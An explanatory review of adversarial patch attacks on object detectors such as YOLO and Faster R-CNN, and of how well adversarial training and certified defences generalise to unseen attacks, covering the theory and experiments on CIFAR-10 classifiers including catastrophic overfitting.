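# Adversarial training on generated attacks as a defence for object detectors: what the evidence shows about generalisation

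## Object detectors, adversarial patches and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. A developer generates inputs that cause the model to err and trains the model on them with the correct labels, usually generating new ones as the model changes. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, and later applied it to object detectors, which find objects such as pedestrians, cars and road signs in an image, draw a box round each one and name its class.

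Many attacks on object detectors are physical. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region, with pixels optimised to make a model err. An attacker can print it and carry it past a camera. A developer can train a detector on thousands of generated patches, but an attacker can still use one that was not in the training set. Whether the training helps then depends a good deal on how the new patch differs from those in the set.

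### What an object detector outputs

A classifier returns one list of probabilities per image, whereas an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class name and a confidence score. YOLO v2, a fast detector that several early attack studies targeted, divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 candidates (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*). Each candidate has coordinates, a probability that the box contains an object (the "objectness" score) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the objectness by the highest class probability, discards candidates that score below a threshold, then removes near-duplicates that overlap heavily and outputs the rest.

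Other designs produce the same kind of list differently. Faster R-CNN, which appears in many defence studies, first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies each region. Developers commonly train both designs on Microsoft COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs with 2.5 million labelled objects (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014, *Microsoft COCO*).

### How average precision works

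Testers usually judge whether a predicted box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two identical boxes are offset sideways by a third of their width, their IoU is 0.5. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions based on IoU. A prediction is a true positive if its IoU with a true box exceeds a chosen threshold, and a false positive otherwise. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found.

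Precision and recall both depend on how confident a prediction must be before it counts. Average precision (AP) avoids the need to choose a single confidence threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, calculated by adding predictions from most to least confident. Suppose a photograph contains two people and the detector draws three boxes, one of them round a lamp post.

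| Confidence | What the box covers | IoU with a true box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | First person | 0.82 | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.70 | Lamp post | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.60 | Second person | 0.62 | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Testers usually smooth the curve by taking, at each level of recall, the best precision available at that recall or any higher one. Here that gives a precision of 1 up to a recall of one half and 2/3 from there to full recall, so AP50, which is AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. The figure varies slightly with the convention. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark, whose procedure *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes, samples the curve at eleven recall levels, which gives 0.85 for the same three boxes.

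A stricter measure changes the result much more. The COCO benchmark, according to the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The box round the second person fails from 0.65 upwards and the box round the first from 0.85, which lowers the average to 0.45 even though the detector hasn't changed. Authors often write "AP" for either measure, some on a scale to 1 and some to 100, so anyone comparing papers has to check first which measure each one used.

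AP also does not show what kind of error an attack caused, so a detector that misses a pedestrian could score the same as one that makes a car brake for nothing. If a patch removes the box around the second person, recall stops at one half and AP50 falls to 0.5. If the patch instead adds a false box with confidence 0.95 while both people are still detected, precision never rises above one half and AP50 is again 0.5.

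### How an attacker optimises a patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set out the idea for classifiers. Earlier attacks altered every pixel of one particular image by a small amount. Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see, and asked for a single sticker that would work in any scene. In their demonstration a classifier labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99%. Their objective was

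$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch $p$ onto an image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size, and $\hat y$ is the label that the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many images, locations and transformations. Because a pattern that succeeds on only one photograph at one angle has a poor average score, the optimisation favours patterns that succeed nearly everywhere, including in scenes outside the attacker's own collection.

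Attacks on object detectors keep this structure but change the quantity inside the brackets. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to make a cardboard patch, about 40 centimetres square, that would hide whoever held it from the detector. They kept the detector's weights fixed, repeatedly pasted the patch onto many photographs of people, and adjusted its pixels to lower the highest remaining objectness score. They randomly varied the patch's rotation, size, brightness and contrast and added noise to simulate what a real camera would record. They also added two terms to the objective to keep the colours printable and the pattern smooth.

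They also ran a control that matters for reading any result of this kind. A patch covers part of the person, and that alone might hide them. With the alarm threshold fixed, a square of random noise left the detector finding 87% of the people it had found before, while the optimised patch cut that to 26%. Most of the effect therefore came from the pattern. (The starting figure of 100% is true by construction, since Thys and colleagues used the detector's own output on clean images as the reference.)

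How well a patch works outside the laboratory depends on the variation its maker included. Eykholt and colleagues found that their early patterns failed as soon as the stop sign moved from its original position in the image, so they had to add random placement to the variations they averaged over. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, argued that earlier attacks covered too narrow a range of views, in one case distances of at most 12 metres and angles of at most 15 degrees. They reported patterns that worked from 1 to 25 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees to either side.

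Some attackers create patches by optimising pixels from random noise. Others search among the outputs of an image generator, which yields patches that look like ordinary pictures. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, assembled 13 attack methods of both kinds. Their patches include plain geometric shapes, dogs and cartoon figures.

### Patches that hide objects and patches that create them

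Zhao and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real object, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object of the attacker's choosing. To hide a stop sign, the attacker must lower the stop-sign score of every candidate box in every grid cell, because one box above the threshold is enough for a detection. To make the detector report a stop sign that isn't there, the attacker needs only one box to clear the threshold, but must raise both its objectness and its score for the desired class.

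Eykholt and colleagues tested both hiding and creating objects on YOLO v2. A poster over a real stop sign hid it in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Stickers meant to create stop signs on a cupboard and an office wall succeeded in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, though the researchers had spent much less effort on these and called the results preliminary. An attack meant to hide an object can also make the detector report a different one. When Thys and colleagues included the class score in their objective, one patch resembled a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class outscored "person".

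An object detector uses context from the whole image, so a patch can affect how it detects objects elsewhere in the scene. Brown and colleagues had expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster, with no effect on the rest of the scene. But *DetectorGuard* (2021), which proposes a defence against hiding attacks, cites earlier attacks that succeeded with patches far from the object. The paper therefore treats patches over the object, close to it and far from it as separate threats. A defence exposed only to patches on people's chests has been exposed only to the first type.

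Besides patches, physical attacks include adversarial textures, which are optimised patterns that cover most of an object's surface, such as the cloth of a whole outfit. A texture can work from several viewing angles because some of the pattern always faces the camera.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The defence is older than the patch. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014), Christian Szegedy and colleagues generated changes to images that were too slight for people to notice and yet made a classifier give the wrong label. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then found a much faster way to produce such changes, by moving every pixel one small step in whichever direction raises the model's error. Developers could now afford to make attacks during training and add them to the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial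 Attacks*, gave the practice its now standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The attack $\delta$ is a change spread over the whole image, and the condition under "max" limits the change in any pixel's value to $\varepsilon$. A common limit for object detectors is 4/255 of the brightness range, which people can hardly see.

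Adversarial training alternates between two loops, so the attacks are updated as the model changes. The inner loop holds the model fixed and searches the permitted changes to an image for the one that most increases the model's error. The outer loop holds the attacks fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly despite them. Goodfellow's single step is a crude version of the inner search. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and returns to the permitted range after each one.

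"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" argues that if training makes the formula's inner maximum (the highest loss that a permitted change to the image can cause) small enough, no permitted attack can fool the model, however it was devised. This holds only if the inner search finds the worst case. The paper tests this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points for individual images, and it reports that the search ended at nearly the same loss each time. It conjectures that other attacks that rely on the model's gradients would do no better. This evidence concerns small changes to small images, and the formula does not cover attacks beyond the limit $\varepsilon$. Training also did not bring the loss near zero on harder data. The paper's best model for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest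 attack.

A patch breaks the limit on purpose, since it changes a few pixels enormously and leaves the others untouched. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, a training method for object detectors, write the corresponding problem with a mask:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta \odot M\|_\infty \le \beta} L_d(f_\theta(x+\delta \odot M), y)\right]$$

The mask $M$ equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the attack changes only pixels inside the patch. The model $f_\theta$ is now an object detector, $y$ contains the true boxes and classes, and $L_d$ is the detector's loss. The limit $\beta$ can be as large as 1, which lets the attacker set any pixel inside the patch to any value. The two loops have the same roles as before.

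The developer now has to choose the patch's size, shape, position and intensity, and these choices define what the detector will be trained to withstand. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 64/255 in their main experiments, about a quarter of the full range. They trained on all 80 of COCO's object classes, not only on people, and placed the patches at random positions within the objects' boxes, because the detector could learn to locate a box from a patch at a fixed position. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. If too many people in the training images carry patches, the detector comes to treat the patch as part of a person and raises false alarms. They gave each person a patch with a probability of one in four.

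Developers also take shortcuts in the inner loop to save computation, because a full search takes several extra passes through the network for every training image. Bayer and colleagues instead optimised one or three patches against a trained detector, trained on those, optimised new ones against the result and repeated the cycle. The "max" in each round therefore covers only a few ready-made patches, far fewer of an attacker's options than the formula includes.

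### Two uses for generated patches

Adversarial training in this sense hardens the object detector itself. The detector is trained on pictures of people with patches, and the correct output is still the box round the person.

A developer can also use the same generated patches to train a separate detector to locate patches, leaving the original model unchanged. In operation, the patch detector runs first, the system masks whatever it finds, and the object detector receives the masked image. Zheng and colleagues built a dataset for this training and for testing. They made 94 patches with their 13 methods against 11 object detectors and pasted them into 94,000 images, of which 56,400 are for training.

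The two defences have to generalise in different ways. A hardened detector only has to find the person, whether or not it recognises the patch. A patch detector has to recognise an unfamiliar pattern as a patch, which is harder when the pattern resembles an ordinary picture. Patch detection is also poorly suited to adversarial clothing, because masking the whole outfit would remove most of the person.

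### What "unseen" can mean

Researchers who test either defence usually say that they used attacks that were not in the training data, but they do not all mean the same thing. Bayer and colleagues held back patches made with the same settings as the training patches. Li and colleagues use "unseen" for attacks such as adversarial textures, which look quite different from anything in their training images. Success on one of these tests is little evidence of success on the other.

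An attack may differ from the training attacks in three ways. It may be a new patch made by the same procedure. It may come from a new method, meaning a different procedure for making patches, such as an image generator instead of direct optimisation. Or it may be a new kind of attack, such as a texture when the training used patches.

Patch attacks differ in which model the attacker optimises the patch against. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses another model, often the undefended version, and hopes the patch also works on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the patch against the defended system itself. If the defence is a patch detector, this means optimising against the whole chain, including the masking step.

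Transfer attacks are a real threat, but their success varies. Eykholt and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on the videos from their YOLO v2 attacks. The poster hid the stop sign in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, while the stickers hid it in 58.9% and 18.9%. Thys and colleagues said that their patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN and suggested optimising against several detectors at once. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) attacked such ensembles and measured how well patterns transfer between detectors, datasets and classes of object.

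Transfer attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 46% against attacks generated on the model itself scored more than 64% against transfer attacks, which Mądry and colleagues describe as the weaker test. An attack that no longer works on a hardened detector may have failed only because it exploited weaknesses of the original detector.

Combining the two questions gives six situations. In the invented examples below, a shopping centre uses cameras to count visitors. Its operator has adversarially trained the object detector on square patches from one optimisation procedure, and a visitor wants to enter without being counted.

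| | Transfer attack (optimised on another model) | Adaptive attack (optimised on the hardened detector) |
|---|---|---|
| **New patch** | The visitor runs the operator's procedure on the undefended detector, from a new random start, and carries the resulting square. | The visitor obtains a copy of the hardened detector, runs the same procedure on it and carries that square. |
| **New method** | The visitor uses an image generator to make a square picture of a dog and tunes it on a public detector. | The visitor tunes the picture of the dog on the copy of the hardened detector. |
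| **New kind of attack** | The visitor wears a coat whose repeating pattern was tuned on the undefended detector. | The visitor wears a coat whose pattern was tuned on the copy of the hardened detector. |

The rows correspond to parts of the masked formula. The visitor's square belongs to the set that the inner loop was supposed to search if it is no larger or more intense than the operator allowed for and sits in a place that the training covered. This applies to both the dog and the abstract pattern. If the hardened detector fails on either, the search missed an attack or the detector could not learn to resist the attacks it found. The coat lies outside the set, so the formula gives no reason to expect protection from it, though some may carry over.

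Attacks further down the table differ more from the training data, but they are not necessarily more dangerous. A badly made coat tuned on a different detector may be less of a threat than a plain square tuned on the detector under attack. Adaptive tests also vary in quality. A careless search will find only a weak attack, even with full access to the model, so a high score may reflect the poor search more than the strength of the defence.

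## What theory says about training on a sample of attacks

A test on held-out patches can support a guarantee if future patches come from the same source. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 patches at random from a patch generator, none used in training, and the hardened detector misses the person on 20 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, then puts the miss rate across all the generator's patches below 6% with 95% confidence.

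An attacker has no reason to pick patches at random. If 2% of the patches work, someone who can try 150 of them on a copy of the detector has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, and can then print it as often as they like. They can also switch to another procedure for generating patches, which the test did not cover. Ordinary generalisation bounds assume that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, but an attacker can choose a different distribution.

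### Two gaps, and a third in practice

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, split the problem into two parts. Let $S$ be the set of changes that the developer trained against and $T$ a larger set that the attacker can use. $L_S(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$ when every image receives the worst change in $S$, and $\hat L_S(f)$ is the same quantity averaged over the training images only. Then

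$$L_T(f)=\hat L_S(f)+\underbrace{\big[L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big]}_{\text{sample gap}}+\underbrace{\big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big]}_{\text{threat-model gap}}$$

The sample gap arises when the detector is given new images under the attacks in $S$, and the threat-model gap arises from attacks outside $S$. A new patch within the limits used in training can exploit only the sample gap, while a patterned coat can exploit both.

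This formula assumes that the developer found the worst change in $S$ for every training image. In patch training, developers rarely do, because they take shortcuts such as reusing a few ready-made patches. The loss they measure is then lower than $\hat L_S(f)$, possibly much lower, and an attacker who searches harder can cause a higher loss with changes that are still in $S$.

### Robust learning can need far more data

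Even with a perfect search, the sample gap can be large. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In the model, an image is a list of $d$ numbers. Images in one class have mean $\theta^*$ and images in the other have mean $-\theta^*$, with independent Gaussian noise added to every number. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has magnitude about 1, and the noise has standard deviation at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

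A single labelled example is enough here to build a classifier that errs on at most 1% of clean images, with high probability. Now let an attacker change every number by up to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ up to one quarter, and above a very small value, the number of examples $n$ needed for a robust classifier satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\;\le\;c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ the requirement grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, so doubling the width and height of an image about doubles the number of examples. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model.

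In the proof, the best estimate of $\theta^*$ that anyone can make from $n$ examples is some vector $\bar z$, and as far as the learner can tell, new images of the two classes are centred on $\bar z$ and $-\bar z$. When $n$ is small, every entry of $\bar z$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can therefore subtract $\bar z$ from images of one class and add it to images of the other, which leaves both classes centred on zero with the same spread. No classifier can then do better than random guessing. The same shift works against every algorithm that learnt from those examples, so the attacker doesn't need to see the model.

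The amount of extra data needed depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues made every pixel either fully black or fully white. Rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme erases a small perturbation, so one example is again enough. Photographs don't have this two-valued structure. When the same researchers adversarially trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, it classified almost all the training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images, against about 87% of clean ones.

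Schmidt and colleagues noted that the lower bound might not hold for real images if the noise is smaller than in their model or if the algorithm builds in prior knowledge about images. The extra data may not all need labels, either. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the expected loss into the ordinary classification error and a term for how much the model's predictions change under attack. The second term does not involve labels, so unlabelled images can help reduce it. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which a larger training set makes a robust model less accurate on clean images.

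The theorem applies only loosely to patches. It assumes an attacker who changes the entire image slightly, whereas a patch leaves most pixels unchanged, so the proof doesn't directly apply. It also concerns a choice between two labels, while a detector outputs a list of boxes. The same risk still applies to detectors, which can withstand every attacked image in their training set and yet fail when the same kind of attack appears in a new scene.

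### When resisting one attack means failing against another

More data cannot close the threat-model gap if resisting the two kinds of attack requires the model to rely on different evidence. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some pairs of perturbation types are mutually exclusive, meaning that no classifier can beat guessing on average across both.

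In a numerical example of their setting, an image has one strong pixel and 100 weak ones, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The strong pixel equals $y$ with probability 95% and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak pixel is $0.2y$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so one weak pixel is almost useless for predicting $y$, but the sum of all 100 has a mean of $20y$ and a standard deviation of only 10.

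One attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.4, like a bounded global perturbation. Another can make changes that total at most 2 and can concentrate them in one place, like a very small patch. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers under each attacker's most damaging attack.

| Evidence used | Clean images | Up to 0.4 on every pixel | Total change of 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
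| Strong pixel only | 95% | 95% | 0% | 48% |
| Sum of the weak pixels | 98% | 2% | 96% | 49% |
| Both, weighted by how informative they are | 99% | 10% | 88% | 49% |

Changing each pixel by 0.4 is too little to reverse the sign of the strong pixel, but it moves the sum of the weak pixels from $20y$ to $-20y$. A total change of 2 is enough to reverse the strong pixel, but it barely affects the sum. Using all the evidence gives the best clean accuracy but doesn't help on average.

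No other classifier would do better. The global attack leaves the strong pixel of an image labelled $+1$ looking like $+1$ but makes its weak pixels look like $-1$. Reversing the strong pixel of an image labelled $-1$ gives exactly the same statistics. A classifier has to treat the two alike even though their labels differ, so its accuracies against these two attacks add up to 100%, and a stronger attack can only lower them.

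Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for small global changes paired with shifts of the image. If a shift can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against the global changes and another can do the same against the shifts. But they estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

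Real images contain more evidence than one strong pixel. A pedestrian's outline, limbs and surroundings extend over thousands of pixels, and a patch on the chest cannot reverse all of them. The conflict was therefore milder on CIFAR-10. Models trained separately on each attack reached 71.0% accuracy under bounded global changes and 66.2% under changes with a limited total, so a single model could have scored at most 66.2% against an attacker who picks the worse of the two for each image. The best model that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both scored 61.1%. The theorem shows that training on one kind of attack can make a model worse against another, but not that this happens with patches and textures.

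Training on every known kind of attack would still not cover mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who combines weakened versions of two attacks. For linear classifiers in their setting, mixing global changes and shifts is strictly stronger than being able to choose either one. A CIFAR-10 model trained on global changes and on rotations and shifts had 65.7% accuracy against whichever was worse, and 56.0% against mixtures.

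### Bounding the loss from an attack nobody foresaw

Dai and colleagues looked for conditions under which the threat-model gap stays small. They divide a model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of the features is

$$\mathcal V(h,T)=\mathbb E_x \max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

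where $T(x)$ contains every version of image $x$ that the attacker can produce. Variation is thus the furthest apart that an attacker can push the features of one photograph, averaged over photographs. Their theorem gives

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T)$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how fast the output of $g$ can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The result follows because the worst image in $S$ and the worst image in $T$ are versions of the same photograph, so their features differ on average by no more than the variation. Multiplying that distance by $\sigma$ and $\rho$ gives an upper limit on the average difference in loss.

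A developer who doesn't know $T$ cannot calculate $\mathcal V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore introduced an expansion function, a rule that turns the variation over the training attacks into an upper limit on the variation over the unseen ones. The limit must hold for every model in the family considered, and it must be zero when the training variation is zero. They proved that, under a technical condition, such a function exists for linear feature extractors when the attacks are changes of limited size. They also showed that none exists when the training set contains only clean images, because every model then has zero training variation, however much it varies under attack.

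Something similar can happen with patches if a developer pastes them only on people's chests. A feature that depends on the legs then has zero variation in training, but a patch on the trousers could change it a great deal. Random placement solves this problem, but textures raise a different one. With linear features, a texture that covers the area of 20 patches could push the features at most 20 times as far as a single patch can, because the effects add up. Neural networks are not linear, and 20 changes that are harmless one at a time may not be harmless together.

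For neural networks, the evidence is empirical. Dai and colleagues measured variation in 315 saved versions of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for each of two types of training attack. They found that a linear function of the training variation, with a fairly small slope, was enough to bound the unseen variation. The test covered bounded changes measured in two different ways, but not patches. When they added a penalty on training variation to adversarial training, accuracy against the worst of several attack types, including warped and recoloured images, rose from 2.5% to 12.6% in one comparison, while accuracy on clean images fell by ten percentage points. They warn that the bound can be quite loose and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly.

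An object detector drops a box as soon as its score falls below a threshold, so a tiny change in the features can change the output abruptly. At best, the theorem would limit how far an attacker can move the scores before the detector applies the threshold.

### Learning without a description of the attacks

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) give the learner no description of $S$, so it has no information about which changes the attacker can make. Instead, it can submit a model and a labelled example to an attack oracle, which either returns a successful attack or confirms that none exists.

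Their simplest algorithm resembles adversarial training. For each training example, the learner submits the example and its current model to the oracle. If the oracle returns an attack, the learner adds it to its data with the correct label and updates the model. The learner stops after a complete pass in which the oracle finds no attack.

The process has to stop because each returned attack is a mistake by the current model, and the number of mistakes has a limit. That limit is the Littlestone dimension of the family of models, written $\text{lit}(\mathcal H)$, which is the largest number of mistakes that an ideal learner can be forced to make if it corrects itself after each one. With probability $1-\delta$, the final model has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ under attack on new examples, given

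$$m=O\!\left(\frac{\text{lit}(\mathcal H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right)$$

training examples and at most $m\cdot\text{lit}(\mathcal H)$ calls to the oracle. The final model depends only on the examples for which the oracle found attacks. The remaining examples act rather like a test set that the model has already passed, which is why the guarantee extends to new ones.

This version makes the demanding assumption that some model in the family resists every permitted attack, although Montasser and colleagues also prove weaker results without it. It also makes the demanding assumption that the Littlestone dimension is finite, and even a finite dimension can be enormous. Even for choosing a cut-off among $n$ points on a line, the dimension is unbounded, growing as $\log_2 n$. A network with ten million 32-bit weights has a dimension of at most 320 million, the number of bits that define it.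 If the true value is anywhere near that, the bound is useless for COCO, which has roughly a thousandth of that number of photographs.

No developer has a perfect oracle for patches either, because ordinary attack software may miss an attack that exists. For an imperfect attacker, Montasser and colleagues guarantee a low error rate only against the same attack procedure, and only if that procedure does not change over time. For patches, the guarantee would cover a new patch from the same procedure, even one optimised against the finished model, but not a patch from a new method. It also applies to their algorithm, not to adversarial training as developers practise it. In 2021 they wrote that no formal guarantee was known for that practice, even against later attacks from the procedure used in training.

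### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that patches within stated limits on size and number cannot succeed against a particular object in a particular image, however the attacker made them. The proof does not use a sample of attacks, so it does not depend on generalising from known patches to unknown ones.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) achieves this by hiding parts of the image. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs an ordinary object detector on the other, then does the reverse. Any line that doesn't cross the patch gives one view in which the patch is completely hidden. If a pedestrian has a patch on the chest, for example, a horizontal line at the waist gives a view of the legs alone.

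In that view the remaining pixels match the clean image, so the attacker cannot affect what the detector finds there. A tester can therefore work out in advance, for every possible patch position, whether the defence will still find the object. The defence must also remove duplicates, since it may detect the same person in dozens of views. It discards boxes from the masked views that match boxes from the full image, then merges the rest.

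The guarantee is narrow. The main analysis covers only hiding attacks that use a single patch. A certified detection must have the right class and a box that covers some minimum share of the object, which can be a weaker requirement than the overlap used for AP50. The defence runs without knowing the patch's size or shape, but the proof requires both, because Xiang and colleagues note that nobody can certify robustness against an unknown or unbounded attack. The guarantee does not cover an adversarial texture over the whole person, because masking half of the image cannot hide the texture and leave the person visible.

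The proper measure of such a defence is certified recall, the share of all true objects for which the proof succeeds. DetectorGuard, the earlier certified defence, could certify only about 10% of COCO objects, even against a single patch that covered 1% of the image and lay far from the object. Xiang and colleagues report certified recall two to six times as high as DetectorGuard's across their experiments, with a loss of about one point of clean performance.

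Zheng and colleagues compared both systems with uncertified defences. They measured AP50 (out of 100) for detecting people who each carried one patch made with T-SEA, an existing attack method. NutNet, one of the uncertified defences, uses a generative model to locate patches by how they differ from ordinary image content.

| Defence | Certified? | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.20 | 43.67 |
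| DetectorGuard | Yes | 68.50 | 70.63 |
| ObjectSeeker | Yes | 69.16 | 71.45 |
| NutNet | No | 87.42 | 86.12 |

These scores measure performance under one attack. ObjectSeeker's 69.16 does not mean that it provably protects 69% of people, and its certified recall on the same images could be much lower. On YOLOv3, it scored 18 points below NutNet and lower than seven of the nine uncertified defences in the comparison. NutNet's score has no guaranteed minimum, and an attacker who optimises a patch against NutNet itself may push it well below 87.

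Certification also takes computing time. Each line adds two runs of the object detector, so the 30 lines Zheng and colleagues used add at least 60 runs per image. They report that the computation ObjectSeeker needs rises exponentially with the number of patches it must allow for, and their comparison includes no score for either certified defence against three patches.

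## How adversarial training fails in experiments on image classifiers

Much of the theory assumes that the developer's search finds the worst permitted attack on every training image. Experiments on image classifiers show what happens when it doesn't, and they also reveal failures that a perfect search would not prevent. Most of these experiments use bounded global perturbations, typically with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images. They are the best-controlled evidence on adversarial training because they are easy to repeat and researchers can vary one thing at a time, but both the perturbations and the images are small.

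### Catastrophic overfitting

A seven-step search by projected gradient descent (PGD) makes training several times slower. The cheapest alternative is Goodfellow's single step, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, shifting every pixel in that direction by the maximum permitted amount would raise the loss the most.

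In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several variants of this step, then attacked each classifier with PGD, using 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
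| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The classifier in the first row looks fine on clean images, but PGD fools it on every test image. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops suddenly to zero, even on the training images, so the model has overfitted to the training attack rather than to the images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which this happened at about epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped at the same moment, so a developer who monitored only that accuracy would have seen an improvement.

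Wong and colleagues suspected that the training attacks were too uniform. A step from the original image changes each pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ or not at all, so the model never trains on smaller changes. A random start adds these smaller changes. Even with a random start, however, a step of 16/255 moves every pixel back to the edge of the permitted range, and the collapse returns.

Later remedies also changed the attack or the loss. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), GradAlign trains the model to have similar gradients at clean and attacked images, while N-FGSM uses stronger perturbations and does not clip the result back to the limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack begins to lower the loss on a few training examples instead of raising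 it. Penalising these examples prevented the collapse in its experiments.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) attributes the failure to drift in the model's weights. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch of FGSM training, and in a rerun with more frequent checkpoints the drop took about 75 batches of images. Pan also tracked a running average of the weights, which many training programs already compute, and the averaged model's accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. Moving gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore gives the optimiser almost no signal to reverse the drift.

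Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. The method also penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked versions of an image. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with these penalties alone, but none did when the reset was added. The models trained with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy over four runs under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts too.

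Developers can therefore detect the collapse and usually avoid it, at least on these benchmarks. Researchers still disagree about its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a hidden trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it partly to the model forgetting features that several classes share.

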